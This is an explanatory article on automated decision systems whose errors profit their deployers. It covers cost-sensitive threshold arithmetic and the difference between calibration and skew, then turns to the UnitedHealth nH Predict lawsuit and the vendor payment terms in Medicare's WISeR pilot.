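# When deployers benefit from their AI system being wrong in a particular direction

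## How a system's errors get a direction, and how a deployer profits

An automated decision system is software that sorts people or cases and recommends or takes an action on each one. Health insurers use such systems to decide which claims to pay, banks to decide who gets a loan, and prisons to estimate which inmates will reoffend. A system's deployer is the organisation that uses it on other people, whether it built the software or bought it from another company, the vendor. All these systems make mistakes, some of which earn the deployer money. It is often hard to tell whether the deployer intended those mistakes.

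Suppose a patient's insurance policy covers a $10,000 treatment, but the insurer's software marks the claim for refusal and the insurer refuses it. The patient pays for the mistake unless she appeals and wins. The insurer keeps its $10,000, and if she never appeals, it may never learn of the error. If the software had instead approved a $10,000 claim that the policy did not cover, the insurer would have lost the money and had a strong reason to find out why. Similar imbalances occur in car insurance, immigration detention, benefit-fraud detection, hotel fees and online advertising.

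### Two kinds of error and a threshold

Most decision systems compute a score for each case and flag the cases that score above a set threshold. In the insurance example, the software looks for invalid claims, and a flag means "refuse this claim". A false positive is a valid claim that the system flags, and a false negative is an invalid claim that it lets through. A system's error profile is how many errors of each kind it makes and who bears them.

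A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of errors a system makes. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) studied more than a million pregnancy check-ups in the Chinese province of Henan, where doctors' judgements of which pregnancies were high-risk matched the outcome about 80 percent of the time. Fewer than 5 percent of the births were abnormal, so a rule that called every pregnancy low-risk would have been right more than 95 percent of the time while missing every abnormal birth.

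Scores are most useful when they are calibrated, which means that stated probabilities match real frequencies: of the claims scored at 70 percent, about 70 percent turn out to be invalid. With calibrated scores, the best place for the threshold follows from what each error costs. The classic source for the rule is Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Let p be the probability that a claim is invalid, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing the claim is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Paying the claim is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Refusal is the cheaper course when

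(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. Otherwise, it depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), an account of methods used at Facebook, gives the example of a doctor who considers an untreated cancer four times worse than needless chemotherapy. The doctor should treat anyone whose chance of cancer exceeds 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent, even though most patients just above that threshold do not have cancer.

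An outsider can also apply the rule in reverse, using a deployer's actual threshold to calculate its cost ratio, which is how many times worse it treats one error than the other. An insurer that refuses any claim with at least a 5 percent chance of being invalid is acting as though one wrongly paid claim were as bad as 19 wrongly refused ones.

### The arithmetic of a wrongful denial

In the doctor's case both errors do harm, but an insurer may gain from denying valid claims. Suppose a valid claim is worth $10,000, patients appeal 10 percent of wrongful denials, every appeal succeeds, and each appeal costs the insurer $500 to handle. Out of 100 wrongful denials, the insurer keeps $900,000 from the 90 that patients don't appeal. It pays the other ten claims and spends $5,000 on the appeals, for a net saving of $895,000, or $8,950 per wrongful denial.

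C_FP is then minus $8,950, while C_FN, the cost of paying an invalid claim of the same size, is $10,000. The formula gives a threshold below zero, and every claim has a probability of being invalid above zero, so an insurer that counts only these sums does best by refusing every claim. Elkan calls a set of costs reasonable only if a wrong decision costs more than the right one would have. He shows more generally that when false positives fail that test and false negatives pass it, the optimal policy is to flag every case. Better software would not change this, because the insurer profits from a denial whether or not the claim is valid.

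Fines, lawsuits and lost customers can change this calculation. They must cost the insurer more than $8,950 per wrongful denial, averaged over all wrongful denials including unnoticed ones, before it has any reason to pay a claim. If a regulator catches one in a hundred, the penalty for each one caught must exceed $895,000. A penalty just above that level would only lead the insurer to pay the claims it is most sure are valid. The average cost per wrongful denial would have to reach $18,950 to raise the insurer's threshold to 50 percent, where it refuses only claims that are more likely invalid than valid.

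The assumption about appeals is close to the real rate in one large American market and higher than the rate in another. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance programme for older people, patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of refused requests for advance approval in 2024, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed refusals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Among people who bought their own cover on the federal website HealthCare.gov, fewer than 1 percent of denied claims were appealed, and insurers upheld 66 percent of the appealed denials, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). If wrongful denials followed the HealthCare.gov pattern, the saving on a $10,000 claim would rise above $9,960.

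The 80.7 percent is an overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that the insurer reversed, not the share of all denials that were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and KFF points out that some reversals may only mean that the first request lacked paperwork. The appeals process can also affect the figure. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives overturn rates of 67 percent in Medicare Advantage and 43 percent on the federal marketplace. One possible reason for the difference is that an upheld Medicare Advantage denial goes automatically to an outside reviewer, which gives the insurer a motive to review its own decision carefully first.

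Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 90 percent of requests in full in 2024, so rules, reputation, competition or professional decency must strongly counteract the $8,950 incentive. Insurers also dispute that most denials are mistakes. In a statement carried in Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*, their trade group AHIP attributed the vast majority of denials to incorrect or incomplete submissions, duplicate claims, unproven or unsafe treatments, and services outside the policy. The worked example shows which of their own mistakes insurers have a financial reason to correct, but not how many valid claims they refuse.

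### Where the direction comes from

The most obvious way to set the direction of a system's errors is to move its decision threshold, which takes minutes. The documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, demonstrates a tool that finds the best threshold for whatever gains and costs the user enters, and those figures don't have to include anyone else's losses.

Changing the mix of examples in the training data can have the same effect as moving the threshold, as Elkan proves, and is less visible. Suppose a learning method normally flags claims that it estimates are more than 50 percent likely to be invalid. If someone randomly deletes three quarters of the valid claims from its training data, the resulting system will in theory flag the claims that the original model would have rated more than 20 percent likely to be invalid. Anyone who inspected the finished system would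 still find an ordinary 50 percent cut-off. Elkan adds that this technique has little effect on some standard learning methods, and recommends setting the threshold openly instead. The choice of what to predict can also give errors a direction. Bakalar and colleagues describe a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical need. Black patients tended to incur lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm understated their need.

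Some systems' errors go in one direction because of what the systems can output. If claims software can return "refuse" or "send to a human reviewer" but never "pay", every claim it decides wrongly without a human is a wrongful refusal.

A deployer may also have several equally good models to choose from. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists the decisions that produce them, such as how to frame the problem, which features to include and what type of model to train. Even the random numbers that start training can make a difference. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) show how much the errors of such models can differ. They rebuilt a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will return to prison after release, and tested several versions on 1,881 people released in 2019. Each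 version flagged the people it predicted would return. One used a standard method called CatBoost, and another gave each person the lowest risk score that any of 78 simple models assigned them. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for people who returned and people who did not, was 70.7 percent for the first and 70.6 percent for the second.

CatBoost wrongly flagged 46.6 percent of the people who stayed out of prison and missed 12.1 percent of those who came back. For the lowest-score version, the figures were 27.8 and 31.1 percent. In this group, it wrongly flagged roughly 250 fewer people than CatBoost and missed about 100 more returns. Singh and Castillo prefer this more lenient version, on the principle that doubt should favour the person who bears the punishment. An institution with other priorities could have cited the same balanced accuracy to support CatBoost. How much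 room institutions have to choose between models in this way will vary. On average, any two of the 78 models agreed about a given person 91 percent of the time, and the disagreements clustered among borderline cases. Whether two models are equally accurate also depends on the measure. By plain accuracy, the lenient version scored higher, at 71.2 percent to CatBoost's 63.6.

Where people make the final decision, they apply their own thresholds. Feng and colleagues show that doctors with equally good information can produce different error patterns because they weigh the two kinds of error differently, and warn against treating such a pattern as a sign of poor judgement. A manager can therefore shift the outcome without changing the software, by setting a quota of refusals or a time limit so short that reviewers can only agree with the flag.

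Repairs may be the least noticed way that a system's errors get a direction. Imagine a claims system that starts out balanced, with 100 errors in each direction every month. Wrongly paid claims show up in the accounts, so engineers trace and fix 80 of every 100. Wrongly refused claims surface only when patients complain, so they fix 10. The system now makes 20 errors a month that cost the insurer money and 90 that save it money, though nobody decided to refuse valid claims.

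### Why a calibrated system can still be skewed

Well-calibrated scores don't necessarily rebut a complaint that a system is biased, though a deployer may cite them in its defense. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims, and its software gives 800 of them a 10 percent chance of being invalid and the other 200 a 70 percent chance. The scores are perfectly calibrated, so 80 of the 800 and 140 of the 200 are invalid. The table gives the errors at three thresholds. The last row is for a cruder model that scores every claim at 22 percent, the overall share that is invalid.

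| Scores | Threshold | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 70% | 20% | 60 | 80 |
| 10% or 70% | 5% | 780 | 0 |
| 10% or 70% | 90% | 0 | 220 |
| 22% for every claim | 20% | 780 | 0 |

Every row would pass a calibration test. In the second row the insurer has skewed the errors by lowering the threshold. In the last row it gets the same result by discarding information and leaving the threshold unchanged. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a discriminatory use of this second method. A bank scores loan applicants only by postcode, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants within each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. The bank gives up profit to discriminate, whereas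 an insurer could save money by ignoring evidence that favours its claimants.

"Miscalibrated" and "skewed" are therefore different charges and need different evidence. An auditor tests for miscalibration by comparing scores with outcomes. To show skew, the auditor has to count the errors on each side and give some account of why the threshold, the inputs and the model are what they are. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that a fair procedure must be calibrated but that calibration is not enough, partly because people could still object that someone had selected a particular calibrated procedure to make them worse off.

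### Chosen, tolerated and unexamined error

Suppose three insurers run identical software and wrongly refuse the same number of claims. At the first, managers compared several thresholds before launch and picked the one that refused the most valid claims, because it saved the most money. This is a chosen error, which the deployer set up because it was profitable. The second insurer set its threshold in good faith. A year later, an audit found that it was refusing hundreds of valid physiotherapy claims, and the managers read the audit and changed nothing. This is a tolerated error, which the deployer knows about, profits from and leaves uncorrected. The third insurer checks every month for claims it should not have paid, but has never sampled refused claims to see how many were valid. This is an unexamined error, which the deployer profits from but has never measured.

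These insurers' decisions look the same, so only their meeting notes, test results and audit reports, or the absence of these, distinguish them. This limits what an outsider can infer from a lopsided cost ratio. Bakalar and colleagues observe that many real systems reach their balance of errors through "heuristics, inertia" and possibly mistakes, without anyone explicitly choosing it, so a threshold that implies a ratio of 19 to one is weak evidence that somebody wanted that ratio. The boundary between the categories can also be unclear. An insurer that audits only its overpayments knows it is doing so, and at some point its decision not to look for underpayments becomes hard to distinguish from a decision to keep the money.

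### Whose costs go into the sum

Treating the two errors unequally is often right, and cancer care is the standard example. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends urgent referral or investigation for most suspected cancers when a patient's symptoms indicate a risk of at least 3 percent. By the threshold rule, that treats one missed cancer as about 32 times worse than one needless referral. The great majority of people referred at that level of risk turn out not to have cancer, but few would call the guideline biased against the healthy. NICE stated the threshold, explained why it wanted one below 5 percent, and weighed the financial and clinical costs of referring more people.

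The example is also easy because a missed cancer and a needless investigation both harm mainly the patient, so anyone who sets the threshold with the patient in mind will count both. Bakalar and colleagues contrast medical treatment with spam filtering. Wrongly removing a post mostly harms the person who published it, while missing spam harms readers. Publishers would therefore set the threshold to filter almost nothing, and readers would filter much more. No neutral formula exists for weighing these harms, so the platform has to decide how much weight to give each group's losses. If it considers a wrongful removal ten times worse than a missed piece of spam, it should remove only posts with at least a 91 percent chance of being spam.

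The insurance case resembles the spam filter, except that one of the two affected parties controls the threshold. Wrongly paid claims can raise premiums, and insurers defend advance approval as a way to limit spending on low-value care. A threshold that favours refusal might therefore be justified if everyone's losses were weighed fairly. But the best threshold for the deployer may not be the best for everyone, as Corbett-Davies and Goel note of banks and lending. In the $10,000 example, patients' losses affect the insurer's calculation only through appeals, which patients file for one denial in ten.

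## UnitedHealth and the nH Predict tool for nursing-home stays

UnitedHealth Group owns both the deployer in this case, UnitedHealthcare, which is the largest health insurer in the United States, and the vendor, naviHealth, which it bought in 2020. The vendor's software, nH Predict, estimates how long an older patient will stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the group, alleging that it used these estimates to cut off care that the patients' policies covered. UnitedHealth denies this and says that doctors make every such decision. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

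### Why a shorter stay is money kept

In traditional Medicare, the government pays for each covered service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member, based partly on the insurer's annual bid and adjusted for the member's age and health. The sum doesn't rise when a member spends an extra week in a nursing home.

Suppose a plan pays a nursing home $500 a day. A 24-day stay costs it $12,000, and a 17-day stay costs $8,500. By ending coverage after 17 days instead of 24, the plan keeps $3,500, whether the patient goes home or stays on at her own expense. (In Medicare's WISeR pilot, by contrast, the vendor receives a share of such savings.) The plan could still lose money if she goes home too early and returns to hospital, which it also pays for. Lower costs may also lead to lower bids in later years, which would pass some of the savings on to members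 and the government.

The nursing home also has a financial interest if it is paid by the day, so its opinion that a patient needs another week isn't neutral evidence. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) argues that Congress brought private plans into Medicare partly because they would be better at controlling costs. It also points out that Medicare covers these stays only for patients who need skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can, as a practical matter, get it only in such a facility. A patient who could have the same therapy at home doesn't qualify, even if she and her doctor both want her to stay.

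### From prediction to denial notice

The memorandum and the sworn statements filed with it describe how naviHealth uses the tool. The process starts with facts about the patient. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that these include her cognition, mobility and ability to carry out daily activities (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The software draws on records of similar patients' stays in skilled nursing facilities, which are nursing homes that provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. It produces a report estimating how long she will stay, how much function she will regain, how much therapy she will get, what help she will need afterwards and how likely she is to return to hospital.

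The estimated stay describes how long other patients stayed, not whether this patient meets Medicare's coverage rules on a given day. If the software predicts the median stay of similar patients, about half of them stayed longer. Some of the past stays may also have ended because an insurer stopped paying, in which case the estimate would reflect those earlier decisions.

The report then goes to a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, who uses it to plan the patient's discharge and help set the dates when naviHealth will review her coverage. On a review date, the coordinator collects records from the nursing home and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, a physician. Coordinators can't deny care. About 1,500 of them work on continuing stays, and about 460 other staff handle requests for admission. Both groups refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical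 directors.

If the medical director decides coverage should end, the nursing home gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, normally at least two days before it ends. She receives a detailed explanation only if she appeals. An independent reviewer hears the first appeal, and if she keeps losing, she can eventually take her case to an administrative law judge. While she appeals, she has to leave or risk paying for the care herself.

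Gene Lokken, whose estate gives the lawsuit its name, was hospitalized in Wisconsin in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. His family alleges that UnitedHealth cut off his nursing-home coverage after about 19 days. According to McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing homes, he lost his appeal and his family paid for months of further care before he died in 2023. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group confirms that he appealed and that it didn't cover the later care, but denies wrongdoing.

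In UnitedHealth's account, only a physician can issue a denial, which is a real safeguard. But even if the account is accurate, the prediction can affect who loses coverage, because it helps determine when naviHealth reviews each case. The tool flags a patient when it predicts that she is about ready to leave, and the flag prompts a review. The flag is a false positive if she still qualifies for coverage. Suppose physicians wrongly end coverage in 5 percent of the reviews of such patients. A patient then has a 5 percent chance of wrongly losing coverage after one review and a 14 percent chance after three. An early prediction can therefore cause more wrongful denials by prompting more reviews, even if no physician ever sees the prediction.

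The memorandum also claims more than its evidence supports on one point. UnitedHealth's lawyers write that medical directors "have never relied on nH Predict" to deny requests for admission, and cite a statement by Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president. In the paragraph they cite, Druga says that from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred such a request to a medical director. She doesn't say whether the directors read the reports or gave them any weight.

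### The 1 percent target

In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported, citing internal documents and former employees, that naviHealth's managers had given staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 percent of the software's prediction in 2022 and within 1 percent in 2023.

One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so if the target applied to each patient, it would not allow even one extra day. It would be a little looser if managers applied it to a coordinator's whole caseload. For a coordinator with 50 patients and an average predicted stay of 17 days, the total is 850 days, and the target allows a difference of 8.5 days. One patient who needs ten more days than predicted would exceed that limit, unless others leave early.

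Accurate predictions wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose the predictions are right on average, and individual stays differ from them with a standard deviation of eight days. The total for 50 patients would then fall within 1 percent of the prediction only about one time in eight. To meet the target regularly, coordinators would have to change how long people stay. They can't easily persuade someone who has recovered to remain in a nursing home, so they would mostly have to shorten stays that run longer than predicted. The target therefore leads mostly to shorter stays, even though it applies in both directions, and the prediction comes close to determining when a patient leaves.

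The managers may have had a better reason for the target, such as getting coordinators to arrange home care on time. But the plaintiffs allege in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) that the company disciplined or fired employees who deviated from the tool's recommendations. UnitedHealth denies that the tool dictated coverage and offered to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay didn't depend on how many requests they denied. It argued that the coordinators' targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. But coordinators decide which cases the medical directors see, so pressure on coordinators can raise the number of denials even if no physician is under pressure.

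### What the "90 percent error rate" measures

The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict "has a 90% error rate." In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knows this and keeps using the tool because only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. As BenefitsPRO (2023) reported, the 90 percent is the share of appealed denials that administrative law judges reversed, so it is an overturn rate from a small and unusual group of cases. *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*, another summary of the complaint, describes the reversals as coming from internal appeals as well as from judges, so it isn't clear which appeals the figure covers.

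If the appeal rate and the reversal rate are both accurate, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Nobody has re-examined the other 99,800. The share of wrongful denials could therefore be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if all of those were correct, to 99.98 percent, if all of them were wrong.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about who appeals. Let e be the share of all denials that are wrong, and suppose that a wrongly denied patient is k times as likely to appeal as a correctly denied one. If appeals always reach the right answer, the overturn rate r is

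r = ke / (ke + 1 − e),

which rearranges to

e = r / (r + k(1 − r)).

With r at 90 percent, the results are as follows.

| Likelihood that a wrongly denied patient appeals, compared with a correctly denied one | Share of all denials that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 95% |
| Equally likely | 90% |
| 10 times as likely | 47% |
| 50 times as likely | 15% |
| 100 times as likely | 8% |

The figure is an error rate, as the plaintiffs call it, only if wrongly denied and rightly denied patients are equally likely to appeal. That seems doubtful, because people with weak cases have less reason to take them all the way to a judge. The figure could conceivably understate the error rate instead, because the patients who most need nursing care may be the least able to fight for it, especially if they are confused or have no family to help.

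The claim has other problems. Appeals don't measure the tool's own error, which is the gap between the predicted and actual length of a patient's stay. The overturn rate also leaves out every patient whose care the insurer approved. And the 0.2 percent figure doesn't appear to be based on UnitedHealth's own members. Plaintiffs in a separate suit over Humana's use of nH Predict give the same figure in their *Class Action Complaint* (2024). It also matches what KFF reported for HealthCare.gov plans in 2021, which are a different kind of insurance. The Medicare Advantage appeal rate given earlier, 11.5 percent, is more than 50 times as high.

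A high overturn rate is still a warning. An insurer that loses nine appeals out of ten has good reason to check a sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If it never does, its errors are unexamined in the sense used earlier, and the longer it ignores the warning, the closer they come to being tolerated. The plaintiffs allege that this happened at UnitedHealth. Their 2026 motion cites a reversal rate of over 80 percent for refused requests for advance approval, but UnitedHealth disputes that this figure describes its own refusals.

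### Evidence from outside the lawsuit

Appealed denials may not be typical of all denials, and re-examining a random sample avoids that problem. In a 2022 report, the Inspector General of the US health department reviewed such a sample from the denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13 percent of the refused requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules, far below the overturn rates on appeal. The finding can't be used to judge nH Predict at UnitedHealthcare, because the insurer started using naviHealth's services on July 1, 2019, a few weeks after the sampled denials.

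The main public source for what happened next is *Refusal of Recovery*, a report that the majority staff of a US Senate investigations subcommittee published in October 2024. Its data end in 2022, so it is now mainly of historical interest. According to figures the plaintiffs quote from it, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The investigators found that the denial rate for skilled nursing facilities alone was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

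The timing of the rise in denials fits the plaintiffs' account, and so does the steep rise in the one kind of facility where UnitedHealth says it used the tool. But UnitedHealthcare also handed much of the work to a new vendor in 2019, and the vendor's staff, training or procedures could have raised the denial rate. The rate also doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong, because the old reviewers may have been too lenient or the new ones too strict.

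A better test would compare denial rates before and after May 2023, when, according to UnitedHealth, naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for admission requests but kept reviewing the requests. If the reports had been causing denials, the denial rate for admissions should have fallen afterwards, and the rate for continuing stays, for which coordinators still used the tool, should have changed less. New federal rules and growing public criticism of insurers at about that time could also have affected the rates, but the comparison would help separate the software's effect from the company's.

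The Senate report also describes a proposed machine-learning tool for flagging denials that patients were likely to appeal. UnitedHealth's lawyers mention the tool in their memorandum to show that the investigation covered more than nH Predict. An insurer could use such a tool to review doubtful cases again before denying them. It could also avoid the cost of appeals by paying the claims of patients who were likely to appeal and denying the rest.

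### What the court will and won't decide

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. He found that deciding them would have required him to rule on matters where the federal Medicare Act overrides state law, including whether particular patients were entitled to more care. The dismissed claims included unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and unfair competition, according to *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory.

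Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The judge could compare the company's conduct with that promise without deciding what care anyone needed.

As a result, the plaintiffs could win by proving that software made the decisions, even if every denial was medically correct, and could lose if physicians really did make them, even if most of the denials were wrong. A judgment might therefore leave unknown how often the tool was wrong and in which direction. It would also leave open the wider legal question of how much a human signature protects a deployer.

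UnitedHealth then tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) requires the company to produce records of how nH Predict works, what its developers intended, what benefits they expected and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgement. It also covers the savings on post-acute care that UnitedHealth projected when it bought naviHealth, the work of its internal AI review board and the performance measures for coordinators and medical directors. Some of the records go back to January 2017 because Elkins considered it relevant how the company's practices changed after it adopted the tool.

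UnitedHealth had argued that trying to maximise profit isn't evidence of bad faith. That may be correct under contract law, but the projected savings could still help show whether anyone chose the tool because it would shorten stays. Planning to save money by finding patients who no longer needed skilled care would be ordinary cost control, but if the plan counted on savings from patients who still qualified, it would be evidence that someone chose the error.

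Elkins didn't require the company to hand over the tool's source code, rules, data or underlying medical guidelines, which she found irrelevant to the contract claims. An outside expert would need these to rerun the predictions and examine their errors directly. The plaintiffs may therefore learn more about managers' intentions than about how well the software works. Another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, notes in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* that the documents won't be publicly available, so the public may learn little about either subject.

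The named patients' records could still help test UnitedHealth's claim that nH Predict only guided care. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth ended coverage after 8 to 19 days in nearly all of their cases. Similar lengths of stay prove little by themselves, since many patients recover over similar periods. Comparing each denial date with the date nH Predict estimated would reveal more. Some clustering around the estimates would fit UnitedHealth's claim, because coordinators use the tool to schedule reviews. The claim would be much harder to defend if medical directors also denied nearly every case referred to them around the predicted date, whatever the patient's condition.

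UnitedHealth obtained an extension to April 29 to produce the documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The plaintiffs have since argued, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that members overpaid for their insurance because their premiums were supposed to buy a review process they didn't receive. UnitedHealth has responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect replace a regulator-approved price. On September 1, 2026, Elkins allowed it to add this defence, and three days later it filed an answer that again denied the central allegations.

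The case is still at an early stage, and the court hasn't decided whether the families can sue on behalf of other members. In May, Elkins gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for permission and said the case should be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have changed, because at the September hearing she extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October 14 and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the schedule (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

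## Medicare's WISeR pilot, which pays vendors from denied claims

In Medicare's WISeR pilot, the deployer and the vendors are separate organizations, unlike in the UnitedHealth case, where one corporate group owns both the insurer and the software company. The deployer is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the government agency that runs Medicare, and it uses six private companies to review requests for treatment. CMS pays these companies a share of the money their denials save and nothing for approvals. It publishes the payment terms, so an outsider can estimate how much a vendor earns from a wrongful denial, but it has published very little about how many denials are wrongful.

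### How the pilot works

WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, brings advance approval to parts of traditional Medicare, which had rarely required it. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives its dates as January 1, 2026 to December 31, 2031. Technical problems delayed the start until January 15, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). The pilot covers six states, each with one vendor: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

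The pilot began with 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, surgery to fuse neck bones, and skin substitutes for wounds that don't heal. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that the administration considers these services prone to fraud or misuse. In April, CMS postponed two more services, one of them deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease.

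A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient. The vendor's software and staff check the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules, normally within three days. The software flags a request when it finds the rules aren't met, so a false positive is a flagged request that does meet them. If the vendor denies the request, the doctor can resubmit it as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with one of the vendor's clinicians. She can also treat the patient anyway and bill Medicare. Medicare will refuse to pay, and she or the patient can then appeal.

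The doctor can also skip the request and treat the patient first. The regional contractor that handles Medicare's bills then holds the claim while the vendor asks for medical records, which the doctor or hospital has 45 days to supply. The vendor decides whether the treatment met the rules, and the contractor pays or refuses the claim based on that decision. This avoids the wait for permission, but doctors risk not being paid for work they have already done.

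### What a vendor earns from one denial

The guide calculates a vendor's payment for each qualifying denial as

payment = averted spending × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier.

Averted spending is what Medicare would have paid, excluding the patient's share. When the treatment has already taken place, CMS calculates this from the claim. When a vendor denies an advance request, there is no claim, so CMS uses a regional benchmark, usually the average Medicare payment in that state over the previous 12 months for visits that included the service.

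The discount removes savings that Medicare would have made without the pilot. For each service and state, it equals the share of 2025 claims that the regional contractors denied as medically unnecessary. The payment rate is 25 percent for every service. The quality multiplier is 100 percent for vendors that score at least 85 out of 100 on CMS's quality measures, 95 percent for those that score from 60 to 84, and 90 percent for those below 60.

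Suppose a vendor denies a request for a treatment with a benchmark of $10,000, and the contractors denied 4 percent of such claims in 2025. Both figures are assumptions. With a good quality score, the vendor earns

$10,000 × 0.96 × 0.25 × 1 = $2,400.

Medicare nominally keeps the other $7,600. The formula doesn't subtract the cost of any care the patient gets instead, so if a patient denied an injection ends up having an operation, the vendor's payment stays the same and Medicare may save nothing.

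The regional contractors have no comparable stake in the outcome. CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Medicare also pays companies called recovery auditors from the overpayments they recover, but they review only claims that Medicare has already paid. WISeR's vendors can earn their share before the patient has had any treatment.

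### Whether the safeguards remove the gain

CMS says it designed the payments to discourage inappropriate denials, and its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. One way to test them is to consider the case that pays a vendor most, in which the vendor denies a valid request and the doctor gives up.

A licensed clinician must review every denial before the vendor issues it. This could prevent many wrongful denials. It also makes denials more expensive than approvals, because approving a doctor's advance request doesn't require the same review. For a cheap service, the extra cost might offset what the vendor gains from a denial. With a benchmark of $400 and the same 4 percent discount, a denial earns the vendor $96, and a careful medical review could cost more than that. For the $10,000 treatment, the vendor would still make a large profit. The clinicians also work for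 the vendor, so their value as a safeguard depends on how much time and independence it gives them.

Even a conscientious clinician may approve the denial of a request for a patient who qualifies for treatment. The guide allows vendors to deny requests that contain technical errors or lack sufficient documentation, and its payment criteria don't exclude such denials, as long as the request contains the basic data CMS needs to calculate the payment. If the doctor never sends the missing documentation, the vendor gets paid even though the patient met the medical criteria.

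The vendor loses its payment if the doctor successfully resubmits the request within 120 days, or if a later appeal succeeds. CMS can recover the money even after paying it out. But a doctor can appeal a denied request only after providing the treatment and having the claim refused, and a hospital may not want to risk $10,000 that way. If the doctor cancels the procedure, there is no claim to appeal. The guide treats a request sent after 120 days as a new one, so a vendor would apparently keep its payment for the original denial even if it approved the same treatment on day 121.

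CMS argues that vendors have an incentive to decide correctly the first time, because they get only one payment per patient per service and must cover the cost of handling resubmissions. The strength of that incentive depends on how often doctors challenge denials. Suppose each clinician's review costs the vendor $100, each successful challenge costs it another $100, and doctors get half of all wrongful denials reversed. Out of 100 wrongful denials, the vendor keeps $2,400 for each of the 50 that stand, or $120,000, and spends $15,000. Its profit is $1,050 per wrongful denial, while approving the same requests would have earned it nothing.

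On these assumptions, wrongful denials stop being profitable only if doctors get more than 92 percent of them reversed. In Medicare Advantage, only 11.5 percent of denials are appealed. Doctors probably challenge a larger share in WISeR, because resubmitting a request is easier than appealing, but the share would have to be much larger to remove the profit.

Low quality scores reduce a vendor's pay by at most 10 percent, or $240 on the $2,400 denial. The reduction applies to all of the vendor's payments for that quarter, including those for correct denials. But a vendor with the lowest score could make up the loss, not counting review costs, with about 11 percent more paid denials of the same value.

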